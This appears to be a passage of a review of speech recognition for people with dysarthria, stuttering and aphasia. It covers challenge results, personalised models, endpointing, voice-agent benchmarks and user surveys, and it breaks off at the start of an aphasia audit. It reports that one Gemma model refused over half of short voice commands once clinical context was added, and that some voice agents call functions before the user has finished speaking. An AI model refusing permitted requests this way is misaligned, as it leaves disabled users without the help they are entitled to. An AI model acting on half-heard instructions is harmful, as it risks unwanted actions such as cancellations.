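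The baseline, Whisper-large-v2 with no extra training, had a WER of 17.82%. The winning team reached 8.11% and also came first on a score for how well the transcripts kept the speaker's meaning. It cut the project's recordings into single sentences, fine-tuned Nvidia's Parakeet recogniser on them, and then averaged several saved versions of the model. Only 12 of the 22 teams had a lower WER than the baseline. The newer Whisper-large-v3 did worse than large-v2, with a WER of 22.81%.

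Two scoring rules make these figures lower than ordinary WERs. The organisers scored each output against both a verbatim transcript and a transcript of the intended words, kept the better score, and capped each utterance's WER at 100%. Both rules also applied to the baseline, so they do not explain the improvement over it. The improvement suggests that much of the difficulty with milder dysarthria comes from a lack of training data.

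A second challenge followed in 2026. According to the Speech Accessibility Project, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS chose it as one of 16 competitions for that year. It uses a larger collection with a better balance of conditions. Its main measure is the character error rate (CER), which counts wrong letters the way WER counts wrong words.

It also adds a track for streaming recognition, in which a system must transcribe speech while the person is still talking, as conversation requires. Alsayegh and Masood estimated a typical wait of 1.6 seconds per utterance for the fastest service on TORGO and 13.1 seconds for the slowest, but people notice delays longer than about half a second. The Speech Accessibility Project measures the time to the first word and the time to the finished text. It will split $10,000 among the systems that no rival beats on both speed and accuracy.

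The organisers had not released results from the final test set when *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (2026) appeared in November. Some scores on the first test set are available.

| System | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' baseline | 21.5% | 15.3% |
| Parakeet (0.6 billion parameters), no extra training | 17.5% | – |
| Muller and colleagues' English model | 14.0% | 9.9% |
| dys-asr's first model | 32.1% | – |

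The third row comes from *CANDOR* (Muller, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), a study that brings together 61 speech collections in 17 languages. These scores are not comparable with the 8.11% from 2025, because the speakers are different and the new set is probably harder.

The last row shows how an error in the data can go unnoticed. It comes from the documentation for dys-asr's *parakeet-ctc-0.6b-sapc2*, a fine-tuned version of Parakeet on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For about a third of the training audio, the transcript included an on-screen question in square brackets, such as "Talk about some of your hobbies", that was not spoken in the recording. The first model therefore learned to write questions that were not in the audio.

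The developers' own test transcripts contained the same questions, so the model seemed to do well, with a word error rate (WER) of 13.5%. Its WER was 22.3% when measured against corrected transcripts, and it did far worse on the official test than the Parakeet model it started from. The developers then removed the questions, dropped recordings longer than 30 seconds, and retrained the model. It reached a WER of 11.5% on their corrected test, compared with 24.6% for the original Parakeet.

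### Adding the diagnosis to the prompt

A clinic usually knows a patient's diagnosis and could give it to the model. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* tests this approach on ten audio-language models, using clips that speech therapists had rated for features such as imprecise consonants and breathiness. Each model transcribed the same clips several times, with prompts that ranged from no clinical information to the diagnosis and a full profile.

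No model made good use of the information. WER changed by less than one percentage point for four models and rose for five others. One of those five, a version of Google's Gemma 4 that reasons in text before it answers, got worse by 20 points because its reasoning displaced the transcript. Audio Flamingo 3's WER fell from 49.5% to about 16%, but this model had been opening its transcripts with a stock phrase, and any clear instruction fixed that.

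For two of the models, the researchers then replaced the clinical profile with other text of the same length. Another speaker's profile did no better than the correct one, and unrelated text harmed transcription almost as much. Extra transcription instructions did the least harm. The models were therefore reacting to the presence of background text in the prompt, whatever it described.

Another Gemma model's refusal rate rose from 2.4% to about 24% when the prompt included clinical information, and it refused 52% of short commands for digital assistants. It responded to the recorded command as if it were a request to the model, saying that it could not help. This is a complete failure for someone who controls a device by voice, and a test on longer sentences could easily miss it.

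Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained small add-on weights for the model Voxtral-Small on the project's recordings and tested it on speakers who were not in the training data. WER fell from 13.9% to 6.7% with audio alone. A version that was also given clinical profiles reached 6.6%, a difference that could easily be chance, and it did equally well with another speaker's profile. Fine-tuning lowered a smaller Gemma model's WER from 30.2% to 20.4%, with or without profiles. Nearly all of the gain came from training on dysarthric speech.

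The study does report a benefit on the hardest clips, those where the audio-only version of Voxtral-Small had a WER above 40%. Adding the profile cut WER on these clips by 11.7 points. This is weak evidence for using clinical information because the researchers selected the clips by the audio-only version's own errors. Any second version that made different errors would look better on those clips and worse on the easy ones, which is the pattern they found. Identifying the hard clips this way also requires the correct transcripts, and the other methods the researchers tried have not worked so far. Only 21 of the rated clips come from people with severe impairment, so the study provides little evidence about the speakers who most need help.

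### Training on one person's voice

Personalisation has produced the largest improvements for severe dysarthria. Huber, Kernahan and Waibel (2026), in *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech*, worked with a German speaker whose dysarthria came from a brain infection. Whisper-large-v3 could not usably transcribe this person's speech (WER 128.4%). The speaker recorded 92 hours of fairy tales, read aloud at home. The researchers then put a fine-tuned model into a phone app, and the speaker's daily use of it, with corrections, added 8.8 hours.

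| Recordings used for training | WER, reading aloud | WER, everyday use of the app |
|---|---|---|
| None | 128.4% | 109.7% |
| 1.4 hours | 15.8% | 38.0% |
| 22.5 hours | 10.7% | 16.1% |
| All read speech (about 90 hours) | – | 7.8% |
| All read speech and the corrections | 9.7% | Not tested, as the model had trained on it |

Huber and colleagues regard 22.5 hours of training as a good compromise, but the right amount depends on what the speaker wants to do. For reading aloud, 1.4 hours brought nearly all of the gain. For everyday use, 1.4 hours still left more than a third of the words wrong, and the additional hours of fairy tales cut the errors to a fifth of that level.

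The true error rate may be somewhat higher than 7.8%, because the reference texts for everyday use came from the app itself. Any small mistake the speaker left uncorrected became part of the reference.

For this speaker, training only small add-on weights gave error rates 15–39% higher than retraining all of Whisper, although the same method had halved Voxtral-Small's errors on the milder recordings of the Speech Accessibility Project. The researchers suggest that severely dysarthric speech differs too much from Whisper's original training data for a small adjustment to be enough. Qwen3-ASR, which leads on the project's clips without adaptation, did worse than Whisper for this speaker, so a ranking on mostly mild speech is a poor guide to which model to personalise.

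The German speaker needed considerable breaks and told the researchers that recording would have been impossible without software for recording at home, unsupervised. *Computer outperforms humans in speech recognition*, an article in Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, describes a Dutch teaching assistant with dysarthria who travelled by train from Amsterdam in a wheelchair to record in a soundproof studio. He had to stop to swallow, and days of sessions produced a little over eight hours of usable recordings.

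The effort may bring other benefits. The German speaker reported speaking more often and with more confidence, knowing the app was there as a fallback. The Dutch speaker said that his speech had improved with practice and that he increasingly left his typing device at home. Both were enthusiastic volunteers, and a person who tires more easily or has less support could well give up after an hour.

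People with mild dysarthria gain little from personalisation because commercial services already make few errors on their speech, while people with severe dysarthria gain the most but also find recording the most tiring. For people with a progressive disease such as ALS, the recordings also go out of date as their speech changes, so they may have to record again when it is harder for them.

An app like the German one reduces the burden by collecting training data during ordinary use, once the first model is good enough to be useful. Another approach is to put a few recordings of the speaker into the prompt and leave the model unchanged. The clinical-prompting study cites one such system, based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached a WER of about 5% on the 2025 challenge data. Most of the speakers in that data have fairly mild impairments, so it is unclear whether a few samples would be enough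 for someone like the German speaker.

Personal recordings also carry a privacy risk. Muller and colleagues point out that when a collection contains recordings of only one person, details such as the country, diagnosis and recruiting hospital can together identify that person to anyone with access to the hospital's patient list. The German app sends its audio to a server, while the Delft model can run on the user's own computer.

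### Human listeners compared with recognisers

An imperfect recogniser can be useful if it helps in situations where the person's listener would otherwise fail to understand. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) asked listeners to transcribe one Dutch speaker with severe dysarthria and gave the same speech to three recognisers, Whisper-large-v3, Google's Chirp 3 and Omnilingual. The listeners and all three recognisers had average word error rates above 70%.

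After fine-tuning on the speaker's voice, the recognisers did better than the listeners but still had a WER above 23%. Zhang and colleagues see spontaneous speech and longer read sentences as the main remaining problems. Delta reports a similar result from a public festival, where the audience got 35.5% of the words right and the Delft team's personalised system got 86.4%.

People seem to have the advantage over speech recognisers when dysarthria is milder. In *Dysarthric Speech Intelligibility Evaluation*, Dam, Berta and colleagues (2026) asked 25 listeners, 19 of them with training in speech therapy, to rate the intelligibility of 15 Hungarian speakers with dysarthria and five healthy speakers. They compared the ratings with scores from four recognisers.

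| Severity | Recognisers | Trained listeners | Untrained listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dysarthria | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Mild | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Moderate | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Severe | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The comparison is rough because the listeners rated their impression of the speech on a scale instead of transcribing it, and a listener can find speech easy to follow but still mishear a word. Also, only three speakers had severe dysarthria. Still, the pattern fits the Dutch results, in which unadapted recognisers did about as badly as people on severely dysarthric speech.

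These results suggest that a personalised recogniser can help a speaker communicate with strangers, such as a shop assistant, a new doctor or a lecture hall full of students. They don't show that it recognises a speaker's words better than their family does, because a festival audience hears the voice for the first time, while a partner or carer has had years of practice.

### What an average error rate hides

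The 8.11% from the 2025 challenge is the best-known figure in this field, but it is an average over speakers who are mostly easy to understand. Speech therapists rated the project's speakers on a seven-point scale, and *Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision* (2026) notes that the intelligibility ratings cluster heavily at the mildest level. The average is therefore a poor guide to how well a system would handle a speaker like those in TORGO's severe group.

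Severity labels are not comparable across collections. Muller and colleagues found severity labels in only 15 of their 61 collections. Some were based on how much a listener understood, others on voice quality or the patient's own assessment, and the researchers knew of no valid way to convert one into another. "Severe" may therefore describe quite different voices in TORGO and in the Hungarian study.

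Differences between individuals are larger still. The corrected dys-asr model's WER ranged from 1.2% to 71.5% across 124 test speakers. It was under 10% for slightly more than half of them and above 30% for 12. The overall WER of 11.5% counts every word equally, so people who recorded more speech have more weight. When each speaker counts equally, the average is 13.8%.

The cause of the speech impairment matters as well:

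| Cause | Speakers | Mean WER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down syndrome | 20 | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| Cerebral palsy | 28 | 20.4% | 17.0% |
| Stroke | 12 | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| ALS | 29 | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| Parkinson's disease | 35 | 7.5% | 5.0% |

People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three-quarters of the test audio in the 2025 challenge, so the average result mostly reflects their speech. Zheng and colleagues found that the winning system had an average WER of 9.6% for these speakers, with a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 5.1% and 3.3 points for speakers with ALS. A standard deviation larger than the mean implies that the system transcribed many speakers with Parkinson's disease very well and a few very badly. Cause and severity are hard to separate in these figures, because people with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome in the collection may have more severe impairments.

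Speech read aloud is easier to transcribe than conversation, as Singh and colleagues found for Parkinson's disease. The German speaker's results after 1.4 hours of training showed this even more clearly. Clinics that plan to transcribe consultations should therefore give little weight to scores on read sentences.

Test sentences that also appear in the training data can inflate a score. Volunteers in the Speech Accessibility Project read many of the same prompts, and 55% of the recordings in the 2025 challenge's final test set used text that was also in the training data. A model that had learned those sentences could recognise them from only a few clear sounds. The organisers excluded such recordings from the ranking. The dys-asr developers included them, so their 11.5% is probably optimistic for new sentences, even though none of the test speakers was in the training set.

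Some researchers make up for scarce recordings with synthetic dysarthric speech, but a good score on synthetic speech is weak evidence of how well a model handles real dysarthric speech. Muller and colleagues' Mandarin model had a character error rate of 4.7% on synthetic speech, which imitated healthy speakers, and 33.7% on recordings of people with dysarthria. The second figure is uncertain because the recordings came from only seven speakers, one of whom supplied nearly three-quarters of the clips. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 60%. For Hungarian, Italian and Dutch, the researchers had so little real dysarthric speech that they used all of it for training and had none left for testing.

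## Tests and user surveys of stuttered speech

Speech recognisers make about twice as many mistakes on stuttered speech as on fluent speech. Newer versions have narrowed the gap and add less text that was never spoken. When researchers ask people who stutter what goes wrong, misrecognised words account for about half of what they report. The other half is the system cutting them off before they have finished speaking, and few studies measure this problem.

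### Whisper on 2,621 podcast clips

Sridhar and Wu tested two versions of Whisper on SEP-28K, a public collection of more than 28,000 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. Each clip is labeled with types of stutter, but the collection has no transcripts, so Sridhar transcribed 2,621 clips by hand, once verbatim and once as the speaker intended. The 542 fluent clips among them served as the baseline.

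| Measure | Whisper-large-v2 (2022) | Whisper-large-v3 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| WER, fluent clips | 23.4% | 23.0% |
| WER, stuttered clips, intended reference | 48.9% | 42.0% |
| WER, stuttered clips, verbatim reference | 43.5% | 41.4% |
| Fluent clips with invented text | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Stuttered clips with invented text | 14.0% | 2.9% |
| Clips with sound repetitions, with invented text | 22.6% | 6.9% |
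| Clips with prolongations, with invented text | 15.4% | 1.5% |

A WER of 23% on fluent speech is high for Whisper, which the researchers attribute to the three-second clips giving the model little context. The short clips probably affect stuttered speech more, because someone who spends two of the three seconds on one sound says only a few words, and each mistake then raises the WER more. The 42% therefore probably overstates the error rate that a person who stutters would see when dictating whole sentences.

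Sound repetitions such as "b-b-boy" had the highest WER, 13–25% above the average for stuttered clips and more than double the rate for fluent ones. Whisper made fewer errors on repeated whole words, which resemble words in its training data.

Sridhar and Wu looked for transcription hallucinations by transcribing each clip twice, because invented text tends to change from one run to the next. They flagged a clip if the two transcripts differed a lot, or if the first contained more than four words that were not in the intended transcript. They then checked the flagged clips by hand.

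This method suits version 2 better than version 3. Version 2 often produced stock phrases such as "thank you", text in a foreign language, or long unrelated passages. Version 3 usually added one or two words to complete a sentence. That is too few to trigger the word count, and the clip could have escaped notice if version 3 added the same words both times. The true rate for version 3 is therefore probably above 2.9%, although the method alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

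Some of the invented text was offensive. Version 3 turned a stuttered "earth" into a string of "oink", and transcribed "I am aircraft hummin" as "I am aircraft handguns". Version 2 transcribed a repeated vowel as "Woof, woof, woof". Sridhar and Wu count such animal noises and nonsense syllables as a separate harm that earlier work on hallucination had not described. Even if rare, a caption like that on a video call would embarrass the speaker in front of colleagues.

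Version 3 did better than version 2 on every type of stutter, except that it was worse at writing down repeated words when the aim was a verbatim transcript. It also tended to leave out repeated sounds. When a speaker repeated the "j" in "so just", version 2 wrote "So, j-j-j-j-j-just" and version 3 wrote "so just".

A later Whisper model also removed disfluencies. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested voice agents, mostly with synthetic voices, and included 150 transcribed calls in which the delivery, a disfluency or the speaker's identity should have changed the agent's response. The transcripts from Whisper-large-v3-turbo contained none of the fillers or repetitions added in the audio. An agent that reads only such a transcript cannot know that the caller stuttered or hesitated.

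Upgrading Whisper from version 2 to version 3 helped people who stutter but made it worse on dysarthric speech. A developer who tests an update on one group of speakers therefore learns little about how it affects others.

### Six recognisers in 2024

*Lost in Transcription* (Mujtaba, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2024), an older study, compares a broader range of products. In March 2024, it tested four commercial services and two open models on FluencyBank, a collection of videos of people who stutter. The sample had 1,373 utterances (about 2.2 hours) from reading aloud and interviews. Speech therapists had retranscribed it because the original transcripts contained errors.

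To get fluent speech for comparison, the team ran the same sentences, without the stutters, through a speech synthesiser. They also added artificial stutters to about an hour of LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings.

| Recogniser | Real stuttering | Same sentences, synthetic fluent voice | Audiobooks with artificial stutters | Original audiobooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 12.1% | 6.3% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
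| Microsoft Azure | 16.8% | 7.3% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Rev.AI | 26.3% | 15.9% | 25.4% | 6.2% |
| Google Cloud | 27.5% | 6.9% | 26.8% | 7.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 38.0% | 10.1% | 25.9% | 3.3% |
| IBM Watson | 47.6% | 16.7% | 56.0% | 19.1% |
| Average | 28.1% | 10.5% | 29.5% | 7.1% |

All figures in the table are WERs. Every recogniser did worse on real stuttering, and the best, Whisper, made about twice as many errors as on the fluent version. Its 12.1% is far below the 48.9% that Sridhar and Wu measured for the Whisper model they used through the same OpenAI service. FluencyBank's longer utterances probably account for much of the difference. In both studies the error rate on stuttered speech was about twice that on fluent speech, so this ratio is a better guide than either figure alone.

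Some of the gap between the first two columns comes from sound quality rather than the stutter, because a synthetic voice is cleaner than a video recording. The team also scored FluencyBank against the intended text, which penalises verbatim transcripts. The products have changed since 2024, so the table is now useful mainly for showing how much they differed. Between Azure and IBM, both commercial services, one made nearly three times as many errors as the other on the same recordings.

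### What artificial stutters can stand in for

Real recordings of stuttering are scarce, so researchers increasingly create artificial stutters to test and train speech recognisers. The evidence for the two uses differs.

The artificial stutters made by Mujtaba and colleagues gave about the same average error rate as real speech (29.5% against 28.1%) and ranked the six recognisers in nearly the same order. But they overstated Whisper's error rate by more than half and understated that of wav2vec 2.0 by about a third. Meta had trained wav2vec 2.0 on LibriSpeech audiobooks, so the artificial speech resembled its training data.

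The artificial set also had no repeated sounds or part-words, the type of stutter that Whisper transcribes least accurately. It had repeated words and phrases, fillers, prolongations and blocks. Of these, prolongations produced the most errors (an average WER of 47%), but the team made them by stretching the start of a word to between 5 and 25 times its natural length, which is extreme.

Blocks seemed to cause few errors, with a WER of 12% or less for every service except IBM's. But the artificial blocks were only silences of one to three seconds inside or after a fluent word, without the strain of a real block. The recognisers also received complete recordings, so no endpointer could end the turn during the silence. Mujtaba and colleagues advise against using their set to train recognisers, or as the only evidence of bias.

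The best recent evidence on training comes from Mandarin. In *Learning from Real Stuttering*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) taught two speech synthesisers to imitate the stutters in AS-70, a corpus of recordings of Mandarin speakers who stutter. They then trained ten recognisers on real speech, synthetic speech or both, and tested them only on real speech. The figures below are character error rates for three of the ten, with synthetic speech from CosyVoice2, one of the two synthesisers.

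| Recogniser | No extra training | Synthetic only | Real only | Real and synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec 2.0 (Mandarin) | 29.0% | 18.8% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 21.1% | 6.7% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 12.3% | 3.9% | 3.5% | 3.4% |

Synthetic speech alone brought most of the improvement, but none of the ten recognisers did better with it than with real speech. Adding synthetic speech to real speech usually helped a little more. In a control experiment on two recognisers, the team used each real recording twice and did not get the same improvement, so the larger amount of data alone does not explain the gain.

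One synthesiser changed only the stuttered part of a real recording, so its output resembled the real speech more closely, and it usually worked better when recognisers were trained on synthetic speech alone. The other, CosyVoice2, generated whole sentences with more variety and usually worked better in combination with real recordings. Lu and colleagues present this as an observation, not a proven mechanism.

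The "synthetic only" column still depends on real speech, because both synthesisers were trained on AS-70 and copied the positions of its stutters. A team working in a language with no such corpus would have neither the training data nor the stutter positions.

Muhammad, Djuliansah and colleagues (2026), in *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language*, used rules and a language model to insert repetitions, prolongations and fillers into written sentences, which a commercial speech synthesiser then read out. Training on these recordings cut a small Whisper model's word error rate on stuttered speech from 81.8% to 12.6%. However, the test recordings were made the same way, so the result shows that Whisper can learn one synthesiser's version of stuttering, but not how well it would transcribe an Indonesian speaker who stutters. The synthetic speech also contained no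 blocks.

Indonesian adds a difficulty because it forms many plurals by repeating the noun. "Sapi" means cow and "sapi-sapi" means cows, while "sa-sa-sapi" is a stutter. The retrained model changed "kota ini" (this city) to "kota-kota ini" (these cities). A system that learns to delete repetitions could make the opposite mistake and turn real plurals into singulars.

In the Mandarin study, before any extra training, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made fewer errors than Whisper-large-v3 on the fluent parts of the recordings (4.4% against 12.0%), but it got only 21% of the stuttered passages fully right, against Whisper's 69%. This is most likely because Qwen3 drops repetitions that the reference transcript keeps. After training on real stuttered speech, Qwen3 got 93% of those passages right.

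### How endpointing cuts speakers off

Everything so far assumes that the recogniser receives the whole sentence. In a voice assistant, that depends on the endpointer, which detects the end of speech. Apple's 2023 account of its work on stuttered speech describes an endpointer that checks the audio in short slices. For each slice, it estimates the probability that the speaker has finished, using cues such as the length of the silence and whether the latest word usually ends a request. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops listening and processes what it has.

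A low threshold for detecting the end of a turn makes the assistant quick but cuts some people off, while a high one makes everybody wait. Fluent conversation favors a low threshold. People leave only about 200 milliseconds between turns, according to *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test suite for voice agents. Systems wait slightly longer. A simulated caller for testing phone agents, described in *Prompts versus Rules* (2026), uses a threshold of half a second, but a stuttering block can easily last longer than that.

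Apple had set its threshold so that the assistant would cut off 3% of requests from the general public. To see how the assistant handled stuttered speech, Apple recorded 91 people who stutter, each reading 121 commands, such as "What is the weather?", and up to ten text messages. Researchers used recordings from the first 50 speakers to choose new thresholds, then tested those thresholds on the other 41, who all had moderate or severe stutters.

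With the standard threshold, the assistant cut off an average of 23.8% of the test group's requests, about eight times the target. Half of the speakers had fewer than 17% of their requests cut off, so others must have had far more. A threshold tuned on people with mild stutters reduced the average to 4.8%. One tuned on people with moderate stutters reduced it to 2.5%, with a median extra wait of 1.2 seconds. Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* that Apple reduced premature endings by 79.1%, which is close to the reduction from the threshold tuned on mild stutters.

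This fix was unusually easy because Apple changed one number and did not retrain the model. The extra 1.2 seconds might annoy people who don't stutter, but letting each user control the setting would avoid imposing the delay on everyone. People recorded short, prepared requests on their own. Someone who is nervous, or who has to find the words as they go, may block for longer.

Apple also reduced the WER of its recogniser on the test group from 25.4% to 9.9% without changing the endpointer. Researchers first increased the weight of the language prior and the penalty for inserting words, which lowered the WER to 12.4%. They then removed fillers and improbable repetitions from the transcript, which produced the remaining reduction. The tuning helped most with repetitions and fillers, and least with prolongations and blocks.

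A stronger prior suits voice commands because people ask assistants for a fairly small range of things. It could make recognition worse in free conversation, which is less predictable, so Apple's figures do not show that this tuning would help with, for example, a medical consultation.

Blocks can also be lost before the audio reaches a recogniser or any other model, because calls and apps often suppress noise and delete silence first. Pattanayak and colleagues simulated such a processing chain on 8,000 SEP-28K clips and measured how well a detector, the kind of model a therapy app might use, could still find each type of stutter. Its F1 score fell from 63.8% to 46.5% for blocks, by 9 points for sound repetitions and by only 2 points for fillers. Noise suppression and silence deletion caused most of the decline, and audio compression caused little. Silence deletion alone removed 78% of the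 silence in the clips.

Adjusting the detector's threshold to suit the processed audio partly reversed the damage, raising the F1 score for blocks to 63.0%. But the detector still ranked a clip with a block above one without a block only 62% of the time on the processed audio, compared with 72% on the original, and retraining raised that only to 63%. Deleting the same amount of audio at random harmed the ranking nearly as much as deleting silence, so the missing pauses don't fully explain the drop. The labels are also loose, because a clip was labeled as having a block if one listener in three heard one.

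### Voice agents and disfluent speech

Badly timed interruptions matter more with real-time voice agents, which listen and talk at once and can carry out tasks. In *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six such systems on 100 recordings of people making requests such as booking a flight or changing a delivery address. The recordings contain fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections. A system passed a task only if it called exactly the right functions with the right details.

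| Set-up | Interrupted the user | Passed, all recordings | Passed, recordings with pauses | Called a function before the user had finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 13.5% | 60% | 56% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 14.1% | 49% | 44% | 17.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 19.2% | 54% | 50% | 16.9% |
| Grok | 25.5% | 43% | 33% | 41.6% |
| Cascade (Whisper and GPT-4o) | 33.0% | 45% | 44% | – |
| Ultravox | 47.9% | 41% | 33% | 23.2% |

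Even the agent that interrupted least talked over the user about one time in seven. Ultravox did so almost half the time, largely because it opened 88% of its replies with a filler such as "Let me check on that", often while the person was still speaking. Waiting longer does not fully solve the problem, since Gemini Live 3.1 gave no response to 22 of the 100 recordings.

Recordings with pauses were the hardest type for GPT-Realtime and the second hardest for each of the other five set-ups. The scores are rough because the 100 recordings covered five types, with only about 20 of each. Fillers and hesitations caused fewer failures. Self-corrections were the hardest type for Grok, Gemini Live 3.1 and the cascade, which passed only 18% of them. This matters for people who stutter because swapping a word mid-sentence to avoid a block can look like a change of mind.

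The last column of the table matters most for vulnerable users. Grok often interrupted less than its early function calls would suggest, because it started work silently while the user was still talking. Searching for flights early is harmless, but cancelling an order early can do harm if the speaker is stuck halfway through naming which one.

The 12 speakers made their recordings from prepared scenarios, and the study does not describe any of them as people who stutter. Its interruption rates are therefore probably lower than someone with frequent blocks would experience. General benchmarks can also hide the problem. In *EVA-Bench*, a conversation passes on turn-taking with a score of 0.8, which its designers explain as four out of five turns being on time. An agent could interrupt a person every time they block and still pass, if they block on only one turn in five.

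### What users want and what researchers measure

In two surveys conducted four years apart, being cut off by voice assistants was at or near the top of the complaints. In 2022, Apple surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter, after a speech therapist had rated their severity. Of the 59 who knew voice assistants, 36 (61%) said being cut off kept them from using one more often, and 34 (58%) said the assistant did not understand them well enough. About 41% reported being cut off often or always.

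In the same group, 22 people did not want others to hear them talking to a device, and 13 said that speaking took too much physical effort. A voice-only service excludes these people no matter how accurate it becomes.

*Aligning Stuttered-Speech Research with End-User Needs* (Toyin, Apampa and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports the second survey, of 40 adults who stutter and 30 speech therapists. About 42% of the adults who stutter used no voice-based AI. The others often described mainstream assistants as barely accessible, and a recurring complaint was, in one person's words, that "they stop listening when you start stuttering". Toyin and colleagues call this the "Impatient ASR" problem.

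Both surveys recruited through speech therapists' networks, and most respondents were aged 18 to 44 with mild to moderate stutters. People who have never seen a therapist, older people and people with severe stutters are probably missing. The surveys asked different questions, so comparing them cannot show whether the situation has improved since 2022.

To compare these needs with the research, Toyin and colleagues classified 228 papers on stuttered speech and technology, published between 2010 and October 2025. Of these, 170 were about identifying stutters, and most of those sort short, pre-cut clips by type of stutter. Both groups in the survey preferred a tool that shows where stutters occur in a longer recording (about 65% of the people who stutter and 80% of the therapists who had a preference). Only six of the 72 papers with "detection" in the title do this.

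The review sorts the papers into seven research areas, and none of them is about endpointing, which is deciding when a system should stop listening. Papers on endpointing may be filed under speech recognition, but the lack of a separate heading suggests that there are few. Most researchers who study recognition feed complete recordings to the software and count the wrong words, as Mujtaba and colleagues did. A recogniser could score perfectly on such a test and still be useless in an assistant that cuts the speaker off after two words.

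Benchmarks also tend to use speech from situations in which people are most fluent. Most respondents said they stutter much more in formal or high-pressure situations, such as a job interview, or with particular people, such as a supervisor. Many recordings, however, are of people reading aloud in a quiet room. Average performance on such recordings is likely to overstate how well a system would handle a call to a bank or an emergency line.

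Other gaps are easier to close. Toyin and colleagues found 152 papers on English and 22 on German, the next most common language. Fewer than one in five papers reported working with people who stutter or with therapists, mostly to collect and label data. More than a quarter of the papers on building datasets presented synthetic ones, although people who stutter said in the survey that they would willingly donate recordings.

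### Whether a transcript should keep the stutter

Survey findings are less consistent on what the text should look like. Toyin and colleagues found that people who stutter generally rated intended transcripts as more useful than verbatim ones, while therapists preferred verbatim transcripts for assessment and planning. Respondents to Apple's survey were also often displeased to find repeated words and fillers in their dictated messages. The reviewers classified about 59% of recognition papers as targeting intended speech and the rest as targeting verbatim speech, but they often had to infer the target from the data because papers rarely stated it.

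In *STEAMROLLER*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for removing the stutter from speech. They interviewed 16 people who stutter, two-thirds of whom said that stuttering made it harder for listeners to follow them, especially at work. They then built a system that transcribes the speech, uses several language-model agents to repair the text, and reads the result aloud in a clone of the speaker's voice.

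In a trial with 23 people who stutter, the repairs lowered WER for people at every level of severity.

| Severity | Participants | WER before repair | WER after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 7 | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 23.5% | 16.9% |
| Severe | 4 | 33.5% | 22.6% |

Participants rated their satisfaction with the repaired text at 4.3 out of 5, and agreed (4.1 out of 5) that it largely kept their meaning. They rated the voice's resemblance to their own lower, at 3.4, and seven said it lacked warmth. The system took nearly four seconds to process a passage of 50 to 100 words, which would be tolerable in a presentation but awkward in conversation.

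Kudryavtsev and colleagues found that a language model can introduce errors when it corrects transcripts without the audio. Speakers in the STEAMROLLER trial could compare the corrected text with their own recording, but a listener on a phone call cannot. A third of the speakers interviewed before the trial had asked to be able to make this comparison.

The case against cleaning transcripts by default is that it treats fluent speech as the only acceptable kind. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that pauses and repetitions carry meaning, can build trust between speakers, and are part of how some people want to be known. They report that many people who stutter want the option of verbatim captions. They also criticise routine steps in building speech recognisers, such as trimming silence from recordings and using synthetic stutters to represent real ones. Three of the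 four researchers, including Wu, have ties to AImpower, the nonprofit behind the Whisper benchmark, so the paper and the benchmark are not independent support for verbatim transcripts.

The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Tang and colleagues want verbatim text to be an option, not the rule everywhere, and they note that preferences change with the setting. Someone might want clean text in an email but verbatim captions on a call with friends. Toyin and colleagues recommend that systems produce both kinds of transcript and that datasets include both as references. Wagner and colleagues added control tokens to Whisper that request one style or the other, and their work suggests that offering both is feasible for ordinary hesitations. Sound repetitions and blocks are harder, because a recogniser cannot restore them on request if it never captured them.

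The choice matters more when someone other than the speaker makes it. A patient usually cannot change the settings of an AI scribe, and a doctor will normally want a clean note. To produce one, the software has to separate involuntary repetitions from deliberate ones. Apple's filter deletes a repeated word only when a language model gives the repetition a low probability, so it should keep "had had" in a sentence like "We had had many discussions". But it may delete the repetition when a patient says "it hurts, hurts, hurts" to show how bad the pain is.

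## Audits of invented text in transcripts of aphasic speech

People with aphasia often pause to find a word, and a speech recogniser may fill the gap with text that nobody said. In an independent 2023 test, OpenAI's Whisper added invented text to about 1% of short clips, more often when the speaker had aphasia. Later versions of Whisper invent much less text. Ordinary errors have been harder to remove. All six services in a follow-up test got more words wrong for people with aphasia than for people without it.

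Both tests were audits. In an audit, outsiders send recordings of two groups of people to a service that is already on sale, and the main result is the gap between the groups. They match the groups as far as possible on traits such as age and education. A benchmark instead ranks models by their scores on a shared set of recordings, and developers often run it themselves.

### The "Careless Whisper" study

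In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews in which people with and without aphasia retell fairy tales, describe pictures and talk about their lives. Only researchers may use the archive, so its recordings were probably not in Whisper's training data. They cut the interviews of 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from people with aphasia and 7,805 from a control group.

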